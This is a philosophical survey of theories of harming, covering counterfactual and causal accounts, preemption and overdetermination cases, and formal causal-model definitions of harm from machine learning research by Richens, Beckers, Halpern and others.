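Whatever one compares X's shot with, Y's bullet still kills Z, and the cannonball is still on its way to Batman. Causal accounts of harm avoid this difficulty by giving up the claim that an act harms a person only if she would have been better off but for it. On these accounts, what matters is what the act brought about. Beckers and colleagues set out the form they share. An event harms a person if and only if there is a state of affairs such that:

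- the event causes that state of affairs; and
- that state of affairs is a harm for the person.

In *What is Harming?*, Gardner illustrates the difference between harming and a harm with a case in which Smith breaks Jones's knee with a baseball bat. Smith's swing harms Jones. The harm is a condition Jones is in as a result, such as suffering eight units of pain from a broken knee. Defenders of the CCA tend not to make this distinction. For them the swing itself is a harm, because Jones would have been better off without it.

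Suppose that Brown would have broken Jones's knees if Smith had not. Smith's swing still caused the broken knees, since causation does not require but-for dependence, and the broken knees are still bad for Jones. Both conditions hold, so Smith harmed Jones. The heart attack likewise harmed Batman, because it caused his death and he would have been better off alive.

Another of Gardner's reasons for preferring a causal account concerns people who would not exist without the act that seems to harm them. In an example of Parfit's, a 14-year-old girl has a child, whom Gardner calls Alex, and he gets a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so Alex is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. A causal account can still imply that conceiving him harmed him, if the bad start is a harm and conceiving him caused it.

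Arguments of this kind may also imply benefits that their proponents deny. *Bontly on Harm and the Non-Identity Problem* (Carlson and Johansson 2019) discusses a community that chooses a risky energy policy. Two centuries later, the policy leads to a catastrophe that kills Mike, who would never have existed under a safer policy. Thomas Bontly argues that the choice harmed Mike by causing the catastrophe and did not benefit him. Carlson and Johansson reply that if it harmed him in that way, it also benefited him by causing the good things in his life, such as his sailboat.

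### What makes a state of affairs a harm

Elizabeth Harman's *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009) begins with the claim that causing a person pain, discomfort, illness, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them. More generally, an action harms a person if it causes them to be in a bad state. If the badness of the state does not depend on a comparison, then what a backup cause would have done cannot affect whether the action harms them.

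Death is a problem for this view. As Johansson and Risberg point out, many people hold that being dead is not bad in itself, so if bad states are intrinsically bad ones, killing someone painlessly does not normally harm her. Harman avoids this conclusion only by including death in her list.

The account also seems to find harm where there is none. If a doctor greatly improves a patient's health but leaves her somewhat ill, the patient ends up in a bad state, though the doctor did not harm her. Harman answers that the doctor keeps the patient out of a worse state and does not put her in a bad one. To avoid this reply, Rabenberg imagines a magician who gives you a new arm to replace one you lost. The new arm often falls asleep and hurts when you raise it above your head. The magician has caused you to be in a new and bad state, that of having a mediocre arm, but he has not harmed you. On Seana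 Shiffrin's version of the account, a harm is a state sharply at odds with a person's will, but Rabenberg thinks mice can be harmed without having wills.

Other causal accounts bring comparison back in, but apply it to the state instead of the event. In the simplest version, a state is a harm for a person if she would have been better off had she not been in it. Beckers and colleagues associate this view with Gardner and Judith Jarvis Thomson. Gardner's own definition has two conditions:

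- an essential component of the state is the absence of something intrinsically good for the person or the presence of something intrinsically bad for her; and
- if she had existed without being in that state, she would have had more of that good or less of that bad.

The first condition allows painless killing to count as a harm, because the victim lacks the good things that further years would have contained. The second explains the verdict about Alex. To find out whether his bad start is a harm, we imagine him existing without it, for instance because his mother had help raising him, rather than never having been conceived.

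Bontly's theory, as Carlson and Johansson state it, contrasts both the act and its result with alternatives, much as Northcott's does. Bontly claims that this handles preemption, although Northcott's similar definition implies that the heart attack did not harm Batman. They differ presumably because Northcott understands causation counterfactually. The solution to the preemption problem comes from allowing one event to cause another that would have happened anyway, rather than from adding contrasts alone.

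Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, holds that an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than she was before. Jones could walk before Smith's swing and cannot walk after it, so Brown's intentions are irrelevant. Such views have trouble with victims who stay just as ill as they were, like the man whose medicine somebody locks away. In a similar case from Johansson and Risberg, a mother gives her recovering son a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic, and he ends up exactly as well off as he was while ill. Zhou argues that the objections critics have thought fatal to his view are not fatal. He also understands harm as harm in some respect, but it is hard to see how that would help here, since the boy need not be worse off in any respect than he was during his illness.

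### Pills

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg argue against many versions of the causal account in *Causal Accounts of Harming*. They aim one case, Pills, at versions on which a state's harmfulness depends on whether the person would have been better off without it. Barney has a painful disease and can take Pill A on Monday and Pill B on Tuesday. He believes that Pill A alone will cure him completely and that the two together will cure him only partially, so he takes only A. In fact, Pill A alone cures him only partially, and the two together would have cured him completely.

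| Pills Barney takes | Effect on his disease | Value of O |
|---|---|---|
| A only (the actual case) | Partial cure | 1 |
| A and B | Complete cure | 2 |
| B only | No cure | 0 |
| Neither | No cure | 0 |

Beckers and colleagues model the case with a variable O for Barney's health and add an equation for Tuesday's choice, B = not A, because he would consider Pill B only if he had not taken Pill A. In fact A = 1, so B = 0 and O = 1. If A is set to 0, then B = 1 and O = 0. Without Pill A, Barney would have had no relief, so the CCA correctly implies that the pill did him good.

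The causal account that looks at the state reaches the opposite verdict as follows:

1. Taking Pill A caused Barney to be partially cured. It even passes the but-for test, since otherwise he would not have been cured at all.
2. To find out whether being partially cured is a harm, we ask how he would have fared if he had not been partially cured. Carlson and colleagues take the nearest such world to be one where he swallows both pills. This is plausible, since that world can match ours until Tuesday. There he is completely cured.
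3. He would therefore have been better off without the partial cure, so the partial cure is a harm. Taking Pill A caused it, so taking Pill A harmed him.

The mistake comes from using two different comparisons. Barney is worse off in the world without the *pill*, but better off in the world without the *partial cure*. Separating the two comparisons also gave the right verdict about Smith and Brown, where Jones still has broken knees if we remove the swing, but not if we remove the broken knees themselves.

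Carlson and colleagues think that Pills also refutes the contrastive version, because they compare the partial cure with a complete one. Beckers and colleagues object that this is the wrong contrast. If the alternative to taking Pill A is not taking it, then the partial cure must be compared with the outcome of not taking it, which is no cure. This objection seems right. Taking Pill A rather than not taking it did not cause a partial cure *rather than a complete one*, since not taking it would not have cured him.

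Johansson and Risberg have another case against contrasts. Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, which contains one club. He would otherwise have given him an even better set, which contains two. Compared with giving Robin nothing, the gift causes him to own an odd number of clubs rather than an even number, since zero is even. But in the nearest world where he owns an even number, he has the better set, so owning an odd number leaves him worse off. The gift therefore counts as harming him, compared with no gift. The argument works only if "an even number" means none when we ask what the gift caused and two when we ask how well off Robin would have been. The model Beckers and colleagues use rules out this shift because it has a single variable for the whole outcome, so the contrast has to be Robin's owning no clubs.

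### Exact levels and broader states

The simpler, non-contrastive version has more trouble. In a case called Many Friends, Batman is sick and a hundred fans are in line to treat him, but only one may. Each of the first 99 has a pill that would make him fairly well off. The last has an equally effective pill that tastes of strawberries, which would leave him slightly better off. The first fan gives him her pill. If she hadn't, the second would have, and so on down the line. The pill causes Batman to be at a certain level of well-being, and the nearest world where he is not at that level is apparently the one where he gets the strawberry pill. This version therefore implies that the first fan harmed him by curing him.

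Someone who strictly forbids backtracking can deny this, because she keeps the first fan's action fixed. Batman then fails to reach that level only if the pill doesn't work, which would be worse for him. Johansson and Risberg find it implausible that the strawberry comparison would be incorrect however the story is filled in. They add that Gardner's defense of her own account relies on a liberal attitude to backtracking, so she cannot easily give this reply.

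A defender might do better to describe the states more broadly. In Pills and Many Friends, the supposed harm is an exact level of well-being. Suppose the relevant state is instead being *no better than* partially cured. Barney's disease put him in that state, and he would have been in it even without Pill A, so it is no longer plausible that the pill caused it. Similarly, the first fan did not cause Batman to be no better than fairly well off, because his illness had already caused that.

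Broader descriptions also help with preemption. In a case like the choking of Phil, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. If the state is having gas in exactly one eye, the spraying seems harmless, because Batman would have been worse off without that state. If the state is having gas in *at least* one eye, the spraying harmed him, because he would have been better off without that state.

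The drawback of this repair is that it makes the second condition almost redundant. If a person were not in the state of being no better off than she actually is, she would by definition be better off. The account now amounts to the claim that an event harms a person if it causes her to be no better off than she is, so every hard question about harm becomes a question about causation.

### Harms that nothing causes

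Johansson and Risberg argue that causation is the wrong relation in some cases. Suppose something stimulates Batman's C-fibers, nerve fibers associated with pain. Johansson and Risberg assume that the stimulation makes him feel pain without *causing* the pain, because it is the more basic fact that the pain consists in. This relation is called grounding, and Thieme also appeals to it. If the stimulation causes nothing else, no causal account can imply that it harmed him. Or suppose Robin strongly wants not to wear synthetic fabrics but is wearing them. On a theory of well-being that treats frustrated desires as bad for people, wearing the clothes is part of what is bad for Robin rather than a cause of it.

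One could say that harming is either causing or grounding a harm. Johansson and Risberg object that this leaves unclear what causing and grounding have in common. The objection is fair, but it matters little for preemption and overdetermination, because bullets and heart attacks cause people's deaths rather than ground them.

Their other objection bears more directly on these cases. They change Many Friends so that the pill raises Batman from a very bad condition to a mildly bad one. His mildly bad condition is still a harm, and the fan caused him to be in it, but she did not harm him. Causing someone a harm would then not be enough for harming her. They make a similar point about verbs. A queen who orders her servants to clean the castle causes it to be clean, but she hasn't cleaned it. Their argument, if it succeeds, supports Petersson in rejecting the principle that harming someone just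 is causing her to be harmed. But the queen acts through other people, whereas X's bullet goes straight to Z, so her example gives little reason to deny that X harmed Z.

### Harm as a negative influence on well-being

The CCA and the causal account both try to capture the thought that harming someone involves affecting her well-being for the worse. Johansson and Risberg conclude that this is a good starting point but that both accounts go wrong in developing it. They propose to leave the thought as it is, so that for an event to harm a person is for it to adversely affect her well-being.

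They argue that counterfactuals cannot capture this relation, using examples that have nothing to do with harm. Making a difference is not necessary, because a stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if some other event would otherwise have done at least as much damage. Nor is it sufficient. Suppose an expert believes that the economy is in bad shape, and that if she had lacked this belief, it would have been because the economy was doing well. The economy would then have been better without her belief, but her belief did not affect it. Causation cannot capture the relation either, because a mediocre performer lowers the aesthetic value of a poetry reading without her performance causing anything relevant to that value.

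It could be objected that "adversely affects her well-being" is just a longer way of saying "harms her". Johansson and Risberg reply that if the two phrases mean the same, that is evidence for their analysis. They also deny that "negatively affects" means "harms", because an ill-advised revision can negatively affect a poem but nothing can harm a poem. We therefore understand what it is to negatively affect something independently of harm. They concede that their account is less informative than its rivals, and suspect that no single kind of fact explains why events affect people adversely. The explanation may sometimes be what an event causes and sometimes what would have happened without it.

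That could sound like Bradley's complaint that harm is a jumble. They reply that poisoning someone and pushing him out of an airplane are very different acts, but murder is a useful concept because it captures what the two have in common.

The proposal is hard to fault as an account of what the word means, but it does much less to settle the argument about the two gunmen. Petersson could accept all of it and still say that X's shot did not adversely affect Z's well-being, since Z was about to die anyway. The stock market crash example is the best answer to him, but it too involves a backup cause. Someone who doubts that X harmed Z may also doubt that the crash hurt an economy that was about to suffer just as badly.

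Johansson and Risberg count it as a virtue that their account leaves unclear cases unclear. In one such case, the Riddler annoys the Joker by keeping quiet in a conversation, but anything he said would have annoyed the Joker just as much. The CCA implies that his silence is harmless and most causal accounts imply that it is harmful, while Johansson and Risberg suggest suspending judgment. That may be right in this case, but a court trying two gunmen has to reach a verdict.

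Eli Pitcovski bases an account of harm on explanation. In *Pitcovski's explanation-based account of harm*, Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) argue that he faces a dilemma over whether an event can explain why a state does not obtain only if the state would have obtained without the event. They think his theory runs into problems either way. If explanation does require this dependence, backup causes presumably raise the same problem as they do for counterfactual accounts.

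### Is each gunman a cause?

In preemption cases, nearly everyone agrees about which event was the cause. Two Shooters is less clear. A causal account implies that X harmed Z only if X's shot caused Z's death, and it is uncertain whether it did. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) asks the same question about two vandals whose rocks hit a window at the same moment. According to individualism, each throw causes the window to shatter, while according to collectivism, only the two throws together do.

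If individualism is correct, a causal account can imply that X and Y each harmed Z. If collectivism is correct, neither shot alone harmed him, and the causal account gives the same result as Feit's. On one simple theory of causation, a cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened, and collectivism follows. On another, a cause is an event that guarantees the effect, given the laws of nature, and individualism follows.

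Schaffer's first argument for individualism appeals to what we use causes for. If you know that a vandal has thrown a rock hard and straight at a window, you can predict that the window will shatter, and his throw helps explain why it did. Had he thrown harder, the window would have broken more violently. Courts would also blame him for the broken window, whereas Schaffer thinks collectivism could support at most a charge of attempted vandalism. The point about blame will not persuade those who, like Talbert, think blame does not depend on causal links to outcomes, but their view does not affect the points about prediction and explanation.

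D. H. Mellor argued that neither throw can play these roles, because the other rock already made it certain that the window would shatter, so neither throw raised the probability. Schaffer replies that a preempting cause can even lower the probability. Suppose a vandal with a weak arm throws first, which stops a stronger one from throwing. The weaker vandal has made the window less likely to break, but if his rock breaks it, he is still the cause.

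Schaffer's best argument is that an unbroken process leads from each vandal's hand to the shattering window. Philosophers who otherwise disagree about causation use the same test to identify the cause in cases of preemption, where the cause's process runs to completion and something cuts the backup's process short. A collectivist can answer that effects usually depend on their causes, and that the shattering does not depend on either throw alone. But preemption cases already show that an effect need not depend on its cause when there is more than one potential cause.

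The process test gives attractive verdicts for a theory of harm. It implies that the heart attack harmed Batman and the cannonball did not, that X and Y each harmed Z in Two Shooters, and that only X did harm in Late Shooter, where Y shoots a corpse. None of the principles of plural harm could distinguish Y's shot in Two Shooters from Y's shot in Late Shooter.

Schaffer also asks what a collectivist thinks each rock does. If neither throw causes anything, it is mysterious how the two together can break a window. If each causes part of the shattering, it is hard to deny that each is a cause of the shattering, since its contribution would have been enough without the other. He attributes the appeal of collectivism to how people describe such cases. They think of nine causes when they hear about nine riflemen, but of one when they hear about a firing squad. Talking about the squad makes mentioning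 a single rifleman seem irrelevant, though his shot is still a cause.

Individualism makes harm harder to measure. Schaffer thinks overdetermination is everywhere, because the eastern and western halves of one big rock can each be enough to break a window. If the rock hits a person instead, a causal account seems to imply that each half harmed her. The amount of harm is also a problem. X's shot and Y's shot each caused the whole of Z's death, so each apparently did him the whole harm of dying, but he lost only one life. A defender has to say that the two harms overlap and that we cannot add them.

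Gardner notes a similar question about greenhouse gases. On a causal account, whether one person's driving harms anyone depends on the correct theory of causation, not on whether the climate would have changed anyway. If causation comes in degrees, as Michael Moore argues, a driver may do harm but have only a weak reason to stay at home.

Beckers and colleagues object that these accounts use the word "cause" without formally defining it. Zhou leaves it undefined on purpose, relying on common-sense judgments so that his view does not depend on any particular theory of causation. This works for Batman, where the common-sense judgment is clearly that the heart attack killed him. It is less helpful for Two Shooters, where Lewis found no clear judgment.

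## Harm measured along chosen causal paths

To avoid harm, a program that chooses medical treatments needs a definition of harm it can calculate with, because it cannot rely on common sense to tell what caused what, as people usually can. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) provides such a definition by changing the CCA in two ways. It compares an act with a chosen default action, and it allows the comparison to be limited to some of the routes by which the act affects the person.

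### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues' motivating example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Under both treatments, 80 percent of patients recover, but they say doctors systematically favor Treatment 1. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, whereas some of those who die after Treatment 2 would have.

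The definition measures this difference. For a finite number of possible outcomes, the harm done by an act is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

- a is the act, x is the circumstances that the act did not affect, and y is the actual outcome.
- ā is the default action.
- P(Y_ā = y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to outcome y′, given what actually happened.
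- U is how good the result is for the person affected, whatever the agent's own aims may be.
- max{0, …} is how much better off she would have been under the default action, or 0 if she would have been no better off.
- Σ adds up the results for every possible y′.

The probability must reflect what actually happened. In the model Richens and colleagues use, half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, and 20 percent are allergic to Treatment 2, whether or not they are robust. A patient who dies after Treatment 2 must have been allergic, and has a 50 percent chance of having also been robust. If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default is no treatment, the treatment did her 0.5 units of harm. Since 20 percent of patients die this way, the expected harm of Treatment 2 is 0.1. A patient who dies after Treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so Treatment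 1 does no harm.

Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Richens and colleagues prove that an act's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the act and the default. For Treatment 1 this is 0.3 − 0, and for Treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1. A system that maximizes expected utility is therefore indifferent between them. To make it avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty:

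V = U − λh

The number λ represents how averse the system is to doing harm. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so Treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is positive.

Aversion to risk does not have the same effect. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages an investment on which Alice expects to make $100, give or take about $100. The assistant knows a trade that would add $10 for certain. If it penalizes variation in her returns, it never makes the trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is heavy enough. If it instead penalizes harm heavily enough, it makes the trade, because losses that the market would have caused anyway do not count as harm.

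### Choosing the default

The default action need not be doing nothing. Suppose Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that Bob wants. If she owes him nothing, the natural default is for her to keep them, so keeping them does no harm. But if she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who ignores guidelines and leaves a patient untreated may harm him, while a passing stranger who leaves him untreated only fails to benefit him. Choosing defaults this way answers the complaint that the CCA treats failures to benefit as harms, but it does so by letting our views about obligations determine the default.

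A suitable default also solves the Dark Knight case, in which a coach, Knight, chokes a philosopher, Phil, whom he would otherwise have dismembered. If the default is leaving Phil alone, the choking did him 10 − 4 = 6 units of harm, whatever else Knight was inclined to do.

Keeping one default for all the options has a further advantage. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments for which comparisons in pairs go around in a circle: B is less harmful than A, and C is less harmful than B, but C is more harmful than A. A simpler case shows how a circle can arise. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, who do best, second best and worst on the following treatments:

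| Patients | Best | Second best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A | B | C |
| Type 2 | B | C | A |
| Type 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of patients do worse on B than on A, two thirds do worse on C than on B, and two thirds do worse on A than on C. Counting the people harmed in each pair therefore does not identify a least harmful treatment. If we compare all three with no treatment instead, each gets a single number, so the ranking cannot be cyclic. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give up counterfactual comparisons and rank treatments by expected utility.

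Other work on machine learning also measures harm against an alternative action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares an AI agent's decision with a baseline decision. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action harms someone if it is better on average than an alternative but leaves her worse off than the alternative would have.

### Alice robs Bob before Eve can

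A default action does not help when the backup cause is somebody else. In the case that Richens and colleagues use for preemption, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Let A = 1 if Alice robs him, E = 1 if Eve robs him, and B = 1 if he still has his clubs:

E = not A

B = not (A or E)

In the actual case, A = 1, E = 0 and B = 0. Bob's utility is 1 if he has his clubs and 0 if he doesn't. The obvious default is for Alice not to rob him (A = 0). Then E = 1 and B is still 0, so the harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. The basic definition therefore has the same problem as the CCA. The case has the same structure as that of the assassin with a partner.

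Richens and colleagues respond that Alice's act affects Bob along two causal paths. It takes his clubs, and it stops Eve from taking them. They think that when we say Alice harmed Bob, we mean what her act did to him apart from its effect on Eve. Their general definition therefore lets us choose which arrows in the causal diagram to include. A variable responds to the default action along included arrows and to what actually happened along blocked ones.

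To find the harm Alice did apart from her effect on Eve, we block the arrow from A to E:

1. Eve's equation still uses the actual value A = 1, so E = 0.
2. Bob's equation uses the default value A = 0, together with E = 0, so B = 1.
3. Bob's utility would have been 1 and is actually 0, so the harm is 1.

Richens and colleagues call this the direct harm. They call it indirect harm if we include only the route through Eve, and total harm if we include every route.

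| Type of harm | Value of A in Eve's equation | E | Value of A in Bob's equation | B | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Indirect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The direct harm is 1, but the indirect benefit of Alice keeping Eve away is 0, not the 1 that would balance it. We calculate the indirect benefit by keeping Alice's theft in place and letting Eve steal as well, and Bob is no worse off robbed by both than by Alice alone. The amounts for separate paths therefore need not add up to the total.

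The same method works for late preemption. In the model of Batman's death, S = 1 if he dies of the heart attack and K = 1 if the cannonball kills him. If we remove the heart attack and block the arrow from S to K, the equation for K still uses the actual value S = 1, so K = 0 and Batman lives. The direct harm of the heart attack is therefore 1. The cannonball does no harm by any path, because Batman would have died of the heart attack without it. Beckers and colleagues agree that suitable paths give the right verdict about the heart attack. But the method depends on having S and K in the model, because the simpler equation D = H or C has no arrow from one cause to the other.

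These verdicts also fit Late Shooter, in which Y shoots a man whom X has already killed. X's shot does direct harm and Y's does none.

Blocking a path also helps with the case of Alexander, who sings to Brian while kicking him. In the version where Alexander is showing off, he would not have kicked Brian without singing. Relative to not singing, the song's total harm is 3, because Brian would have been at 0 instead of −3. If we block the arrow from the song to the kick, Brian would have been at −8 without the song, so the song's direct harm is 0. Johansson and Risberg wanted this verdict, and Immerman's account could not give it.

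### Two Shooters has no path to block

Richens and colleagues do not discuss two gunmen who fire at once, but their definition yields a result for this case. Let X and Y represent whether each gunman fires, and D whether the victim dies. The equation is D = X or Y, and all three variables equal 1. Let the default for each gunman be not firing, and let survival have utility 1 and death utility 0.

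The only arrow from X's shot leads straight to Z's death. If we include it, the equation uses X = 0 and Y = 1, so D is still 1 and the harm is 0. If we block it, the equation uses the actual value X = 1, and the harm is again 0. The same reasoning applies to Y's shot. So neither shot harmed Z, directly or in total.

Adding more detail to the model makes no difference. We could include a variable for each bullet's flight, but X's shot has no effect on Y's bullet, so there would still be no arrow between them to block. Even if there were, blocking it would not help, because blocking an arrow makes the backup behave as it actually did. This removes the threat from Eve, who did not actually rob Bob, but Y did fire, so his bullet still kills Z.

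The definition therefore treats preemption and simultaneous overdetermination differently, whereas the CCA treats them alike. Anyone who shares Lewis's view that people have no clear judgments about simultaneous overdetermination may welcome this, but it is a worse result for a system that is supposed to avoid harm. A system penalized for direct harm incurs a penalty of λ if it robs Bob in Alice's position, even though he will lose his clubs anyway, but it incurs no penalty if it shoots Z in X's position, however large λ is.

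We get a different answer by treating the two shots as one action. Suppose a single variable represents what X and Y do together, and the default is that neither fires. Z lives under that default, so the two shots together did 1 unit of harm. Feit likewise holds that the gunmen harm Z together. Petersson objected that if they hadn't both fired, one of them still would have. His objection doesn't apply here, because the person asking has chosen the default and need not find the nearest possible world. But she could equally have chosen the default in which only X fires, which would make the harm 0, so the disagreement between Feit and Petersson becomes one about which default to use.

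The definition also has no equivalent of Parfit's requirement that the group be the smallest one. If we add the blackbird's song to the joint action, with silence as its default, the harm is still 1. The definition also doesn't divide the harm between the gunmen. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, divides responsibility in such cases. In one of its examples, only changing both of two redundant agents prevents the bad outcome, so each gets half the responsibility.

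Richens and colleagues developed their definition for a single agent performing a single action, though they say it can be extended. Treating two acts as one is reasonable for Al Capone, who both shot and bombed Moran, but harder to justify for two gunmen who have never met.

### Path and default as part of the question

Richens and colleagues treat the default and the paths as part of the question, which they call a harm query, and give no general method for choosing either. A complete query consists of a causal model, a utility function, a default action or policy, and, optionally, a set of paths.

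They compare this to asking whether a treatment is effective, which has no answer until we know whether the alternative is a placebo or another drug. The answer also depends on which causal paths we count. Suppose the placebo patients in a trial also receive extra care. Comparing the two groups directly gives the total benefit of the treatment. To find what the treatment itself does, we should exclude the effect of the extra care. Both figures are correct, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug will probably want the second.

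Richens and colleagues say that "Did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous in the same way. They suggest blocking a path when we do not want to count what happens along it as a natural consequence of the act, for example when the path runs through other people's responses. In the case of a mercy shot, however, they would include the path through another person. Beckers and colleagues object that this much freedom lets a modeler tailor the verdict.

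This position resembles Northcott's, on which there is no fact about harm until we specify a contrast. Its advantage is that people who disagree about Alice can see whether they disagree about the facts, the default or the paths. But a defender of the CCA can easily reply that by overall harm she always meant total harm, and that Alice did none. She can agree that the robbery did direct harm and still deny that it left Bob worse off. The remaining dispute is about which of the two quantities should matter to us. Richens and colleagues suggest that both might matter for AI systems, with a larger penalty for direct harm than for harm that comes about through other agents' actions.

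### Direct and indirect harm in a population

In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) ask how many people a treatment harms by each path when it works partly through a mediator, a variable that the treatment affects and that in turn affects the outcome. A cancer drug, for example, may attack the tumor but also have toxic side effects. Yan and colleagues compare three outcomes for each person: the outcome without treatment, the outcome with treatment if the mediator had stayed as it would have been without treatment, and the outcome with treatment and its full effect on the mediator. Direct harm is a fall from the first outcome to the second, indirect harm is a fall from the second to the third, and total harm is a fall from the first to the third.

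In their example, a population consists of two groups of equal size:

| Group | No treatment | Treatment, mediator unchanged | Treatment, mediator changed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Direct only |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Indirect only |

Half the population suffers direct harm and the other half indirect harm, but nobody suffers total harm. A regulator who looked only at total harm would miss that a safer version of the treatment might be possible for each group.

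Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so researchers can usually establish only a range for the share of people harmed. Yan and colleagues applied their method to an experiment that offered American families vouchers to move to less poor neighborhoods. The program improved adults' mental health on average, but they estimate that it worsened the mental health of at least 27 percent of participants by routes other than neighborhood poverty. The range for harm through neighborhood poverty is 0 to 97 percent, which is almost uninformative. Both results depend on assumptions, including that no unmeasured factor distorts the comparison.

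This work lets researchers estimate path-specific harm, but it does not solve the preemption problem. Yan and colleagues hold the mediator at the value it would have had *without* the treatment, whereas Richens and colleagues hold it at its actual value. Suppose Alice's robbery is the treatment and Eve's behavior is the mediator. Without Alice's robbery, Eve would have robbed Bob, so we hold her to robbing him. Bob then loses his clubs whether or not Alice acts, so the direct harm is 0. The indirect and total harm are also 0. Alice's act counts as harmful only if we separate the direct path from the indirect one and also hold Eve to what she actually did, which was not to rob Bob.

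## Harm defined by actual causation and a default utility

Blocking an arrow in the causal diagram gives the right verdict about Batman only if someone chooses the right arrow. Beckers and colleagues replace that choice with a rule from the theory of actual causation, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Their definition of harm combines this rule with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm.

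### The modified Halpern–Pearl test

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again, and the definition of harm uses this modified version. An event, or a group of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both occurred.
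2. There is some set of other variables such that, if we change the event while holding those variables at their actual values, the outcome changes.
3. The cause has no idle parts, meaning that no smaller group within it meets the first two conditions.

The set of variables held fixed in the second condition can be empty. The condition is then the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause. Holding variables fixed matters when there is a backup cause. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point out that her rock hit it and his did not. Halpern therefore lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, but he does not let us suppose that Billy never threw, because Billy did throw. The third condition removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

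Beckers and colleagues, like Northcott, state the test with contrasts. Once we have chosen which variables to hold fixed, the equations determine the outcome of the alternative act.

### The default utility

An event harms a person, on their definition, if:

- the utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility; and
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

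(They add a third condition for what they call strict harm, which matters when the alternative would have led to something worse.)

The second condition is easy to meet because any available alternative will do. For instance, giving a poor man $100 rather than $200 meets it. But if the default is that he receives nothing, the gift leaves him better off than the default and so does not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues illustrate the default with a diner who leaves no tip. This seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect and depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The equations and utilities can be the same in both places, so only the default distinguishes them. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a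 patient in great pain, for example, can treat this as a disagreement about the default. The flexibility is slightly awkward for their own objection that Richens and colleagues leave the modeler too free to choose paths. Still, the default is easy to choose in the cases of gunmen and heart attacks, because nearly everyone would set it at the victim staying alive.

The default can also be out of reach. If surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, she ends up below the default of good health even when it succeeds. It does not harm her, because no alternative would have left her better off. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, apply the same idea to amounts. If o is the actual outcome, o′ the contrasting one, u the utility and d the default, then the harm relative to that contrast is:

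max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The harm an event does is the largest such amount across all contrasts. Suppose Alice owes $100 for a meal, a 20 percent tip is customary, and each dollar of the tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter. The default is then 0.2. If she has only $5 left and leaves all of it, she does no harm. If she leaves only $1 of the $5, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

### Batman and the drone

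In the model of Batman's death (S = H; K = C and not S; D = S or K), S = 1 if the heart attack H kills him and K = 1 if the cannonball C does. The definition applies to the heart attack as follows:

1. In fact H = 1 and C = 1, so S = 1, K = 0 and D = 1. The heart attack and the death both occurred.
2. The heart attack fails the but-for test, because K becomes 1 if we set H to 0 and hold nothing fixed.
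3. If we set H to 0 and hold K at its actual value of 0, then S = 0 and D = 0. Batman lives, so the second condition is met.
4. The heart attack is a single event, so it has no idle parts. It caused his death.
5. Let death have utility 0, and let survival and the default both have utility 1. Death is below the default and worse than survival, so the heart attack harmed Batman, and the amount of harm is 1.

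The cannonball fails the test because if we set C to 0, S is still 1 and Batman still dies, whichever variables we hold fixed. Nor do the cannonball and the heart attack together count as a cause, since the heart attack passes the test on its own and the third condition therefore rules out the pair. By contrast, all the principles of plural harm put the cannonball in a harmful pair. The same reasoning gives the natural verdict in Late Shooter, where X's shot harms Z and Y's shot into the corpse contributes nothing.

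Holding K at 0 has the same effect as blocking the arrow from S to K, but nobody has to choose which arrow to block. The dependence only has to appear when *some* set of variables is held at its actual values. Checking every set becomes intractable in large models, though Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small.

They also describe a military case. A drone must decide whether to bomb a camp it cannot identify. One of two neighboring camps holds civilian refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone considers only the refugees' expected utility, so bombing looks attractive. Bombing saves the refugees if the camp belongs to the rebels, and if it belongs to the refugees, they would have died anyway. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to be the refugees'.

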